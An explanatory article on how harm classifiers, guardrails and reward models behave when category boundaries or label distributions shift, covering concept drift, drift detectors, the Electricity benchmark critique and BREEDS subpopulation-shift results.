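# Testing What Classifiers and Reward Models Have Learned When Category Boundaries Are Redrawn

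## What it means for a category boundary to move

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. Engineers usually build one with machine learning. People label many examples with the correct category, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match those labels. Some categories, such as animal species, hardly change. Others are set by people, and an online platform can change what it forbids overnight. If it starts to allow some messages that it used to forbid, a model trained on the old labels will get them wrong. Whether such errors show that the model never learned the right category depends on what changed.

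### Harm classifiers and reward models

A harm classifier decides whether a piece of content is allowed. Platforms run these classifiers on users' posts. Companies that offer AI models also run them on what users type and what the model produces, and engineers call a classifier used this way a guardrail. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers of a traditional harm classifier curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a content policy, the written rules for what is allowed. The classifier never receives the policy text, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, and developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. The announcement introduces a family of open safety models that take both the policy and the content as input. Most tests still use a single policy. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*,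 observe that developers typically train and evaluate image guardrails under one fixed policy, as if safety were a property of the image. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) cites UnsafeBench as an example, a test set whose categories come from OpenAI's content policy for its DALL-E image generator.

A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train another model. The method grew out of attempts to learn objectives from human feedback instead of writing them by hand. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) credits InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, with demonstrating the now-standard sequence: fine-tune a language model on examples, train a reward model on ranked responses, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that score well. The training data are typically pairs in which people preferred response *a* to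 response *b*. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, give the usual loss for such a pair, the quantity that training drives down, as

−log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13. Reward models of this type, which Wang and colleagues call discriminative, output a number directly. Generative reward models are language models that read a description of the task and write out which response is better. Either type answers a question of classification, whether *a* beats *b*, and so it has a boundary that can move. A developer who used to want thorough answers and now wants brief ones has reversed the correct ranking of many pairs without touching a word in them.

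### What can change between training and use

Let X stand for an input, such as the text of a message, and Y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X).

P(X) is the distribution of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input. When the input fully determines the label, P(Y|X) is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The product of P(X) and P(Y|X) is the joint distribution P(X, Y), which can also be written as P(Y) P(X|Y), as *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey of drift detection, explains. In that form, P(Y) is how common each label is, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs with a given label.

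Suppose a platform receives 1,000 messages in a day: 100 threats, 100 slurs, 200 insults to public figures and 600 harmless messages. Its rule blocks the first three kinds, and a classifier applies the rule perfectly. The table shows that day and four ways a later day might differ.

| | Threats | Slurs | Insults to public figures | Harmless | Messages to block | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
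| Original day | 100 | 100 | 200 | 600 | 400 | 100% |
| Covariate shift | 300 | 50 | 50 | 600 | 400 | 100% |
| Label shift | 50 | 50 | 100 | 800 | 200 | 100% |
| New kind of threat | 100, all of an unfamiliar form | 100 | 200 | 600 | 400 | 90% to 100% |
| Redrawn boundary | 100 | 100 | 200 | 600 | 200 | 80% |

Overall accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on each kind of message, weighted by that kind's share of all messages. Each row changes a different part of that calculation.

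Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. A classifier that labels every kind of message correctly still scores 100% when the mix of messages changes. A classifier whose only errors are missing half the slurs would score 95% on the original day, but 85% on a day with 300 slurs and 400 harmless messages. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes the standard correction, which is to retrain with each example weighted by its new frequency divided by its old one. For the second day, each slur would have a weight of three and each harmless message a weight of two thirds. The developer needs a sample of the new inputs to calculate these weights, but no new labels, because the correct label for each message has not changed.

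Label shift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of the labels, while P(X|Y) stays the same. In the table, the share of messages to block falls by half, while threats, slurs and insults keep their proportions to one another. This is also a covariate shift because the text of each message determines its label, an overlap the textbook chapter notes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) explains that the two kinds of shift differ when the text leaves the label uncertain. Suppose the phrase "you're finished" occurs in 10% of messages that deserve blocking and 1% of those that do not. If 40% of all messages deserve blocking, a message with the phrase deserves it 87% of the time. If only 20% do, that probability falls to 71%, so P(Y|X) changes even though the rule for blocking stays the same.

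Subpopulation shift is a change in the kinds of item that make up a category, and the term has two senses. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, treats the data as a mixture of K kinds with weights α₁ to α_K and defines the shift as a move to new weights β₁ to β_K, as on a day with more threats and fewer slurs. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, study test data containing kinds that were absent from training, such as Dalmatians for a model whose training examples of dogs were all poodles and terriers. Similarly, a platform might begin to receive threats that consist of a photograph's description, "the blue door, the broken gate", sent to the person whose home it shows. The rule covers these threats, but the classifier's record doesn't show whether it will block them, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 90% to 100%. The reweighting correction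 doesn't help because it divides by the old frequency, which is zero.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the correct label for the same input changes. The last row of the table shows a redrawn boundary, which is concept drift caused by a new definition. The platform decides to permit insults to public figures, but the classifier still blocks all 200 of them, and its accuracy drops to 80% although no message has changed. It still catches every threat and slur, but half of what it blocks is now allowed. González and colleagues describe the same pattern in document search, where a whole group of documents "switches class" because the searcher no longer considers them relevant. Only P(X) stays fixed in such a case. In the example, the share of messages to block falls from 40% to 20%, and threats go from a quarter of the blocked category to half of it.

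Authors do not use these names consistently. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that researchers who study data streams, in which examples arrive over time, commonly call any change in P(X,Y) concept drift. They then distinguish "real" drift, in P(Y|X), from "virtual" drift, in P(X) alone. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) reports that some authors reserve "concept shift" for abrupt changes and "concept drift" for continuous ones. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) counts any change in P(X) as covariate drift and calls it "pure" when P(Y|X) does not change. Names vary most for label shift, which González and colleagues call prior probability shift and for which they list half a dozen other names. The narrow sense of concept drift, a change in P(Y|X) at any speed, isolates the change that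 matters for a category of harm, a change in the correct label of a given item.

The 80% in the table has a close counterpart in practice. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 50,000 public posts from the RedNotes platform on hostility between men and women, and 20 expert moderators sorted them into four levels of risk. Policy revisions then changed the labels of 10,000 posts, a fifth of the total, but not the posts themselves. The study measured precision (of the posts a model puts in a level, the share that belong there) and recall (of the posts that belong in a level, the share the model puts there), averaged over the four levels. A model fine-tuned with policy information in its training context fell from 77.2% precision and 76.6% recall to 65.1% and 65.6%. A drop of 11 or 12 points after a fifth of the labels changed is not surprising, because relabeling a post the model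 already misjudged adds no new error and sometimes makes the model's old answer correct.

### Two causes of a changed label

P(Y|X) can change because people redefined the category or because the world changed in a way the inputs do not record.

Reclaimed slurs show how an unrecorded fact can do this. Michel points out that some minority speakers have taken over words that others use against them. Even human annotators find it hard to judge messages containing these words without information about the speaker. Suppose a platform's rule has always allowed members of a group to use such a word among themselves, but the classifier receives only the text. At first, outsiders write all 100 of the slur messages, and blocking every one is correct. A year later, members of the group write 60 of them. The rule is the same and the texts may be the same, but the probability that such a text deserves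 blocking has fallen from 1 to 0.4. The classifier still blocks them all, so its accuracy has fallen to 94%.

Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, describe such cases with a hidden context variable C that determines the state of the data. Their example is a recommendation system whose user changes mood and so wants different things from the same catalogue. Written out, the probability of a label is an average over contexts:

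P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, C=c) P(C=c|X), summed over all contexts c.

If the contexts change in frequency, P(Y|X) will drift even when the label depends on X and C in a stable way. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) allows for this by treating the label as a draw from a distribution, whereas older theory assumed a function that gives each input one label. If the developer can record the missing fact, here the speaker's membership of the group, it becomes part of X and the drift becomes an ordinary covariate shift.

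When a category is redefined, there is no such fact to find. The platform could learn everything about an insult to a senator, its author and its audience, and still need to know the rule to decide whether the message is permitted. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), concept shift occurs in domains whose classes depend on a frame of reference. The textbook chapter's examples fit that description: diagnostic criteria for mental illness, job titles, and the names of soft drinks in different parts of the United States. The only missing variable is the definition itself. If the definition in force is treated as another input, D, then P(Y|X,D) can stay the same when D changes. Song and colleagues treat the definition this way when they call acceptability a relation between an image and the policy being enforced.

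The two causes may look identical from the labels alone, since in both cases items that used to get one label start to get another. But a platform that rewrites its rule knows what it has changed before the first new label arrives, and can state the change in a sentence. It can learn of a shift in who is using a word only through investigation or fresh labels.

### Why an untouched model cannot follow a redrawn boundary

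A trained classifier whose parameters stay fixed is a function: the same input produces the same output. If the correct answer for an input changes and the input does not, the function cannot be right both times. For two definitions that disagree about a share *s* of the inputs, and a classifier that chooses between block and allow, this gives an exact limit. On every disputed input the classifier agrees with one definition and contradicts the other, so

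accuracy under the old definition + accuracy under the new definition ≤ 2 − s.

Insults to public figures make up a fifth of the 1,000 messages, so the two accuracies can add up to at most 180%. The perfect classifier reaches that limit with 100% and 80%. Another classifier could score 100% on the day after the change only if it had permitted the insults all along, in which case it scored 80% on the day before. The same limit applies to the average accuracies of a language model that sometimes blocks an item and sometimes allows it, because its odds of blocking that item are fixed.

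The textbook chapter gives the most extreme case, in which all cats count as dogs and all dogs count as cats from tomorrow, but the pictures stay the same. Someone who has only the pictures cannot tell that anything has changed. González and colleagues conclude that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, and that any remedy requires a later phase of learning in which the model is informed of the change.

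The 200 errors are therefore no evidence about what the classifier learned. One classifier might have learned a general notion of abusive language, and another might be matching words against a list. If both were perfect under the original definition, both now score 80% and get the same 200 messages wrong. A human moderator who hadn't seen the memo would make the same mistakes. The platform still has to correct the errors, but they measure how much the two definitions differ, which anyone could have computed without running the model.

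The argument applies only to inputs whose correct label has changed. It does not apply to a classifier that misses an unfamiliar form of threat, because the rule was the same throughout, a condition Santurkar and colleagues insist on by keeping the task identical between training and testing. It also does not apply to a model that has been given the new definition in some form. Retraining produces a different function, while supplying the revised policy as text or editing stored examples that the system consults changes the input. In the system that Lu and colleagues built, the models stay frozen and each new post takes its label from a vote among similar past cases. After the policy revision, the researchers changed the labels in the library of cases. Precision fell on average from 84.6% to 82.9% and recall from 83.9% to 82.8%, a much smaller loss than the fine-tuned model suffered.

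### Four views of what to test instead

If errors by an untouched model are uninformative, the evidence has to come from another kind of test. The intended category is the set of cases that the people responsible for a system want it to pick out. The learned objective is the rule the trained model actually applies, which may match the intended category on the training data but differ from it elsewhere. There are four competing views on how to find out whether the two agree.

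On one view, the current labels define the category, so a model's behavior before the change matters little and testers should measure how fast it recovers. A tester would release new labels for some of the insults and count how many the system needs before its accuracy recovers from 80%. Much of the work on data streams takes this approach, including drift detectors that raise an alarm when a model's errors or inputs begin to change.

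On another view, the definition should stay fixed while the category's members change. The tester keeps the platform's rule and gives the classifier threats of a kind absent from its training data, just as BREEDS tests models on breeds of dog they were not trained on. Because the correct answer has not changed, a failure counts against the model.

People who think a written definition sets the category would test a model by putting the definition in its input and changing it. For example, they would show the model the same insult to a senator under an old rule and a new one that require opposite verdicts. An item presented under two such rules is called a flip pair, and the model passes only if it gets both verdicts right. A classifier that ignores the rule fails every pair, however accurate it is under either rule alone, and one that tosses a coin for each verdict passes a quarter of them.

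The remaining view starts from the observation that several categories can fit the same training data. "Abusive language", "anything that would distress the person it names" and "any message containing a word on this list" could all fit the original 1,000 messages without an error. To find out which of them a classifier has learned, the tester looks for messages that belong to some of these categories but not others, such as a courteous threat or a news report that quotes a slur, and records how the classifier labels them. Flip pairs raise the same doubt, because a model might pass them by reading the rule or by permitting whatever topic appears near the word "allowed".

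## The view that current labels define the category

Researchers who study data streams treat the newest correct labels as the definition of the category. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, describe the learner as "chasing a moving target", where the target is the distribution P_t(X,Y) at time t. On this view, there is no further question about what the category really was, and a good learner makes few errors before it catches up.

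### From STAGGER to streaming continual learning

Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, illustrated the problem with a fox hunting rabbits whose coats are brown in summer and white in winter. The fox has to revise its idea of prey as the seasons change. A single wrong prediction might be noise or the first sign of a change, and the learner has to tell which. Their program, STAGGER, kept a set of candidate descriptions such as "small and red" and adjusted a pair of weights for each according to how well it predicted the labels. When an established description began to fail, the program went back and tried others.

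Schlimmer and Granger tested STAGGER on simple objects under three successive definitions of one concept: small and red, then green or circular, then medium or large. With three sizes, three colors and three shapes, there are 27 kinds of object, and the first two definitions disagree about 16 of them. A program that had learned the first definition perfectly would be right about only 11 kinds, or 41%, just after the switch. STAGGER's accuracy fell at each switch and then recovered. Recovery took considerably longer when it had seen more than four times as many examples of each definition. Animals likewise find it harder to revise what they learned after longer training.

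The FLORA programs in Widmer and Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996) forget old examples and rely only on a window of recent ones. A narrow window holds too few examples for a stable description, while a wide one slows the reaction to a change. One version, FLORA2, cuts its window by 20% when its accuracy is low and falling, or when its descriptions become too long for the number of examples they cover. Widmer and Kubat tested it on the STAGGER definitions, switching to a new definition every 40 examples. Its accuracy dropped sharply after each switch but soon approached 100% again, and it recovered faster when successive definitions were more alike. They also note that no learner can track some changes, such as a rule that switches at random between including everything and including nothing after every example.

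Current research still emphasizes recovery but also addresses what a model should forget. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) explain that streaming methods concentrate on the current concept and relearn an old one from scratch if it returns. Researchers in the neighboring field of continual learning try to preserve old knowledge, usually assuming that new tasks do not contradict earlier ones. Cossu and colleagues want to combine the two approaches and base the decision to forget on whether drift is virtual or real. In virtual drift, as they define it, the inputs move into a new region, or concentrate in one the model has rarely seen, but every earlier item keeps its label, so the model should keep what it knows and add to it. In real drift, earlier items change labels, and the model should not preserve both answers.

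*Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts* (Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira, 2021) likewise concludes that real drift always requires a model to forget at least part of what it learned. After the platform redraws the boundary, the classifier has to forget the ban on insults to public figures but retain the bans on threats and slurs.

### Forms of drift and how researchers score a learner

Drift also varies in speed and pattern. In a sudden drift, all new labels follow the new rule as soon as the platform permits the insults. In a gradual drift, some labels follow the old rule and others the new one for a while, perhaps because moderators learn of the change on different days. In an incremental drift, the definition changes in steps, as when the platform permits insults to heads of government, then to ministers, then to anyone in public life. In a recurring drift, an old definition returns, such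 as a ban that applies only during election campaigns. Changes in raters' standards can also cause drift even when the written rule stays the same.

Widmer and Kubat simulated gradual drift by lowering the probability that an example followed the old definition. The probability fell from 1 to 0 over 50, 100 or 200 examples. During each transition, the mixture of old and new definitions resembled noise, but the learner, FLORA2, still regained high accuracy shortly after the transition ended.

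Researchers usually score such a learner by prequential evaluation, also known as test-then-train. For each input, the model predicts a label, receives the correct one, updates its score and learns from the example before the next input arrives.

A slow recovery can be hard to see in the overall score. Suppose a classifier's error rate jumps from 5% to 25%, then falls steadily back to 5% over 400 messages. The change causes about 40 extra errors, which lowers accuracy over a stream of 10,000 messages by only 0.4 percentage points. The drop is clearer in accuracy over recent predictions, and Widmer and Kubat averaged accuracy over the last 20 predictions in their test of gradual drift.

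### Streams in which the rule switches at a known time

Testers can measure recovery time only if they know when the change happened. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) gives this as the reason most comparisons of drift detectors use synthetic data. A program generates the items, labels them by a rule and switches the rule at a chosen moment. The three STAGGER definitions became a standard stream of this kind.

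Another, SEA, is named after an algorithm that Street and Kim (2001) introduced in *A streaming ensemble algorithm (SEA) for large-scale classification*. Each item consists of three numbers, and its label depends only on whether the first two add up to more than a threshold. A switch moves the threshold, so items whose sums lie between the old and new values change labels.

The rotating hyperplane produces continuous change. In two dimensions it is a straight line that separates positive from negative items and slowly turns, relabeling the items it passes over. In general, the boundary is the set of inputs x for which θᵀx = 0, where θ contains one weight for each number in x, and the drift changes those weights. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) uses a turning line to show that a learner's accuracy can improve throughout a drift if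 its estimate gets closer to the true line while that line moves. A falling error rate therefore does not show that the definition has stayed the same.

Many synthetic changes are large. Oliveira and colleagues measured the severity of a drift as the share of inputs whose label changes. In streams with 10% label noise, severity was 88% to 90% for the Sine streams, in which each switch reverses the definition, and 24% to 50% for their SEA stream. The platform's redraw changes 20% of labels, about the same share as the policy revision on RedNotes.

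### How a drift detector raises an alarm

Read and Žliobaitė define concept drift as an unforeseeable change, which would exclude a platform's scheduled revision of its content policy. The platform can start retraining without waiting for a drift detector to raise an alarm. A detector is more useful to an outside supplier whose customers change their rules without telling it.

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method, which monitors a model's errors. After i labeled examples, let p_i be the share the model got wrong. The standard deviation of that share, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

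s_i = sqrt(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).

While the definition is stable, the error rate should fall or level off as the model learns. The method stores p_i and s_i from the point where their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2 s_min and an alarm when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 3 s_min. If the error falls again before reaching the alarm level, the method treats the warning as false. After an alarm, it trains a new model on only the examples that arrived since the warning.

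Suppose a harm classifier has a 5% error rate over 1,000 messages, and none of its errors concern insults to public figures. Then p_min is 0.05 and s_min is about 0.0069, so the alarm threshold is about 0.0707. The platform then starts permitting these insults, which make up a fifth of the messages, and the error rate on new messages rises to 25%. If the errors arrive evenly, the warning comes after 35 more labeled messages and the alarm after 71. By the alarm, the classifier has made about 68 errors in 1,071 messages, so p_i ≈ 0.0633 and s_i ≈ 0.0074, and their sum just passes the threshold.

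The delay depends heavily on the circumstances, as the same calculation shows for other cases:

| Error before the change | Labeled items before the change | Error after the change | Further labeled items until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 25% | 71 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 25% | 220 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 7% | about 12,000 |
| 30% | 1,000 | 50% | 175 |

A longer record delays the alarm because the old successes dilute the new errors in the running average. Small redraws are much harder to detect. If the error rate rose from 5% to only 6%, evenly spaced errors would never trigger the alarm. The last row could describe a reward model that disagrees with raters on 30% of pairs, then on 50% after the raters begin to favor brief answers. Preferences that drift unannounced would produce errors the same way.

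In experiments by Gama and colleagues on the STAGGER definitions, the method reduced the final error of a neural network from 35.1% to 0.2% and that of a decision tree from 26.5% to 1.6%. It did not help a perceptron, a model that can draw only straight boundaries, on a stream whose positive items lay inside circles. The error there was 41.0% without detection and 41.3% with it. The method detected no drift in census data from a single point in time, where the researchers expected none.

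*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which avoids the problem of a long record. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. It splits the window at different points and compares the average of the older part with that of the newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window grows while the averages are stable and shrinks after a change, so the user does not have to choose its length. Bifet and Gavaldà also prove bounds on the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

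### Why a detector needs labels

Both detectors need correct labels to calculate an error rate. Monitoring the messages alone, without labels, cannot detect a change in the definition if the mix of messages stays the same.

If P(X) is the same before and after the redraw, any sample of unlabeled messages has the same distribution under both rules. Everything a detector could calculate from the sample also has the same distribution, including word counts, the share of messages the untouched classifier blocks and its average confidence. It follows that

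P(alarm | the rule changed) = P(alarm | the rule did not change).

Any alarm is a coincidence, and more messages or a better detector would not change that. Hinder and colleagues express real drift as a statistical dependence between the label and time, given the input. A detector cannot measure that dependence without labels, so their survey of unlabeled streams covers only virtual drift.

A new rule may change what people write. If users post more insults once the platform permits them, the inputs shift and a detector may pick up the change. But a heated election campaign could cause the same shift even if the rule stayed the same. Aguiar, Krawczyk and Cano (2022), in *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams*, warn that virtual drift, where the inputs change but the category boundary does not, can set off false alarms and lead to unnecessary, resource-intensive adaptation.

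Even when labels are available, a model's errors are only an indirect sign of drift. Hinder and colleagues describe the link between a model's loss and real drift as vague and dependent on the type of model. A classifier that already permitted the insults would make fewer errors after the redraw, so the Drift Detection Method would not detect the change.

Labels are also slow to arrive. Aguiar and colleagues list abuse and hate speech detection among the uses of stream learning, but note that experts may be unable to label much of a stream or to label it quickly enough. Researchers still test most algorithms on fully labeled streams. If moderators review 1% of a platform's messages, the 71 labels in the example come from 7,100 messages.

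### The dispute over the Electricity benchmark

Real data streams seldom come with a record of when the definition changed. The Electricity dataset covers the New South Wales electricity market in 45,312 half-hour steps, and the task is to predict whether the price goes up or down. Gama and colleagues tested their detector on it but acknowledged that they did not know whether or when drift occurred.

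*How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) showed that high accuracy on this dataset need not come from adapting to drift. Prices rise and fall in long runs, so a predictor that ignores the inputs and repeats the previous label is right 85.3% of the time. If successive labels were independent, it would be right only 51% of the time, because 58% of the labels are "down" and 0.58² + 0.42² ≈ 0.51.

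Žliobaitė also tested a detector that raises alarms at random. After each alarm, the classifier restarts and predicts from the labels it has seen since. With no alarms, the classifier always predicts "down" and scores 58%. Its accuracy rises with the number of alarms, up to 85% when it restarts at every step. Žliobaitė ran 12 standard methods on the same data, and only two did better than repeating the previous label. Of 17 results from earlier publications, 11 were worse than repeating the previous label. Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues raise a similar objection to other well-known datasets, where labels also come in runs and there may be only minor changes.

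The Electricity data contain good evidence of a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X). *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* cites earlier work that places a sudden drift on 2 May, when wholesale trade between neighboring regions began and three previously constant inputs started to fluctuate. This evidence does not show that the correct label for any given input also changed.

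Improved accuracy is weaker evidence. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) reports that a detector significantly improved two classifiers on Electricity, but leaves open whether it detected abrupt changes or accumulated gradual drift. Random alarms could also have improved accuracy. In *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025), a model's error rate has no major jumps and settles near 14.6%, which the paper attributes to the model's capacity to adapt. However, predicting that each label will repeat the previous one gives almost exactly the same accuracy, 85.4%.

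A better reply is to accept that successive labels depend on one another and treat the task as forecasting. Read and Žliobaitė recommend giving the model earlier observations as inputs for such data. *AIBL* (2026) still uses the Electricity dataset but reports only how well each method predicts the next label. It gives no recovery times because the dataset does not mark when drift occurs.

Moderation queues can have runs too. If a coordinated campaign sends 300 copies of one insult within an hour, a classifier that just repeats the moderator's last decision will look very accurate. Žliobaitė recommends comparing classifiers with that simple predictor, which takes almost no work and would expose the problem.

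### What fast recovery shows about a harm classifier or reward model

A platform has good reason to care about recovery, because its users are subject to the current rule and a classifier that takes a week to follow a revision makes wrong decisions for that week. If a model returns to 5% error after training on a few hundred new labels, the platform knows that it can correct the model and roughly how much labeling that takes, which it could not learn by testing the model before this further training.

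Recovery speed is much weaker evidence about which category the model had learned before the change, because much of it depends on other things. STAGGER recovered more slowly after more training on the old definition, FLORA2 recovered faster from smaller changes, and the Drift Detection Method took three times as long to raise an alarm when the record was ten times longer. Two models that had learned the same category could therefore recover at very different speeds.

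A system can also perform well without a description that matches each definition. Widmer and Kubat tested FLORA3, which stores old descriptions for later use, on the three STAGGER definitions in a repeating cycle. It generally recovered faster than FLORA2 once the definitions began to repeat, yet it never stored exactly three descriptions and usually stored between four and seven. Oliveira and colleagues studied a model that had kept up well with a mild drift and found that part of it still assigned the old label to a region that now belonged to the other class.

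The number of labels a model needs carries some information. If a classifier sees seven newly permitted insults and then handles the other 193 correctly, it must treat those messages as alike in some respect, but the result does not show which. In the worked example, the Drift Detection Method trains a new model on the 37 messages from the warning to the alarm, of which about seven are insults to public figures and about four are threats. If none of the four threats mentions a politician, the new model could fit all 37 labels by permitting any message that names one. Similarly, a reward model could learn to prefer shorter answers when the raters objected to repetition, if the shorter answer in every pair was also the less repetitive one.

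Someone who takes the current labels as the definition can reply that the next labels will correct these mistakes. They will if the relevant cases appear and someone labels them. Until then, the classifier may let through a threat against a senator that both the old and new rules forbid.

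## The view that new kinds of member test a fixed category

A tester can hold some kinds of member back from training instead of waiting for such a threat to turn up in the stream. Santurkar and colleagues do this with images in BREEDS. On their view, a model that has learned "dog" from poodles and terriers should recognize a Dalmatian, and an error counts against the model because the category already included Dalmatians.

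### How BREEDS divides a category

BREEDS reuses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 classes such as "papillon" and "parking meter". These classes belong to WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, so the broader categories above them already exist. But Santurkar and colleagues found this hierarchy unsuitable for a test of vision. It is based on meaning, so umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings" although they look nothing alike. Its "dog" branch is 25 times larger than its "cat" branch, so entries at the same depth can differ greatly in breadth. Some entries also have several parents, which would put one photograph in two categories.

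The researchers repaired the hierarchy by hand. They deleted entries with no visual meaning, such as "covering", and moved others up or down until entries at the same depth were about equally specific. They gave every entry a single parent and dropped the ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere.

Once the tester chooses a depth, the remaining steps are automatic. Each entry at that depth becomes a category, and its kinds are the ImageNet classes below it. A program draws the same number of kinds for every category, then randomly splits each category's kinds into two sets. The model trains on the first set, with only the category as the label, and the tester measures its accuracy on the second. In one task, the training images of bears show sloth bears and American black bears, and the test images show polar bears and brown bears. Both sets come from the same dataset, so a difference in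 how people collected the photographs is unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy.

| Task | Categories | Kinds per category in training | New kinds per category in the test | Examples of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 13 | 10 | 10 | mammal, furniture |
| ENTITY-30 | 30 | 4 | 4 | fruit, carnivore |
| LIVING-17 | 17 | 2 | 2 | bear, ape |
| NON-LIVING-26 | 26 | 2 | 2 | fence, ball |

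The tester can make the test harder by holding out kinds that are far from the training kinds in the hierarchy. Models lost considerably more accuracy on these splits than on random ones.

### How people did without the category names

Failing the test would mean little if the two halves of a category had nothing visible in common, so Santurkar and colleagues gave a version of it to paid annotators. Each annotator saw two unnamed groups of 20 training images, one group from each of two categories, and then assigned 12 more images to one group or the other. Some annotators sorted images of the kinds they had just seen, and others sorted images of new kinds.

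New kinds reduced the annotators' accuracy only slightly, and for ENTITY-30 and LIVING-17 the difference was within the margin of error. When the researchers compared their best model, DenseNet-121, with the annotators on pairs of categories, the model was clearly better on familiar kinds and worse on new ones.

Even with the names hidden, people had knowledge that the model lacked. Someone who sees a group of poodles and terriers will think "dogs", and already knows that Dalmatians are dogs. The study shows that people can recognize categories they already have, but not that anyone could work out those categories from the training images alone.

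### What the models did in 2020

The results for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, are typical. The researchers trained it starting from random parameters.

| Task | Accuracy on familiar kinds | Accuracy on new kinds | Accuracy on new kinds after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| ENTITY-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| LIVING-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
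| NON-LIVING-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Santurkar and colleagues summarize the drop as more than 30% in most cases. It ranges from 28 to 47 percentage points across the three ResNets they tested, and only the ENTITY-13 drops are below 30. The models had still learned a good deal that carried over to new kinds. ResNet-50 reached 58% accuracy on kinds of animals it had not been trained on, compared with 6% for guessing among the 17 categories.

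The last column reports a further experiment, in which the researchers retrained only the network's final layer, which turns the features computed by earlier layers into a choice of category. Using labeled images of the new kinds, they recovered between 58% and 81% of the lost accuracy, so the earlier layers must have computed features that could separate polar bears from wolves. But the retrained model had labels for the new kinds, so its score, like fast recovery in a data stream, does not show how far the original category extended.

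Training methods meant to make models robust helped little. Adversarial training, which exposes the model to images with small changes chosen to cause errors, raised ResNet-50's score on NON-LIVING-26 from 41.8% to at most 42.6%, well within the margin of error. Blanking out random patches of the training images raised the score of a smaller network, ResNet-18, on LIVING-17 from 58.2% to 59.6%. Training ResNet-18 on images with altered textures instead lowered its score to 44.0%.

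A later paper, *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift* (Mukherjee, Garg and Roy, 2021), taught a ResNet-18 more about how categories relate by giving it one output for each level of the hierarchy down to the category. Each output learned only from images that the outputs above it had classified correctly, so the network learned to recognize a bear among animals it had already placed in the right broader group. Accuracy on new kinds rose from 57.0% to 60.5% on LIVING-17, from 42.1% to 42.9% on NON-LIVING-26 and from 49.6% to 50.3% on ENTITY-30. Training on the hierarchy evidently did not help the network much in recognizing unfamiliar members of a category. The errors did become milder. On LIVING-17, the average number of steps through the hierarchy from the predicted category to the correct one fell by about 11%.

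### Recent models trained from scratch

Networks that start from random parameters still show drops similar to those reported in 2020. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained five architectures, including two much newer than ResNet, on LIVING-17 and NON-LIVING-26, and accuracy dropped by 29 to 39 points on new kinds. Generative classifiers, which learn what images of each category look like and pick the category that makes a new image most probable, have done somewhat better. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), they were more accurate than the 2020 models on new kinds in LIVING-17 and ENTITY-30 when accuracy on familiar kinds was equal, with a much larger advantage on ENTITY-30.

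Accuracy on new kinds depends heavily on the variety of the training data. Su and colleagues also used a set of 25 categories in which the number of training kinds varies widely. With 117 kinds of dog in the training data, accuracy on dogs fell only from 98.7% to 96.0% when the breeds were new. With two kinds of bear, accuracy on bears fell from 88.3% to 19.3%. Because categories differ in other ways too, the researchers also ran a controlled version that fixed the number of images per category and varied only the number of kinds. Accuracy on new kinds was 26.1% with one training kind per category and 45.8% with four. A platform should therefore expect less from a classifier trained on 10,000 examples of the same sort of threat than from one trained on 10,000 examples from many sources.

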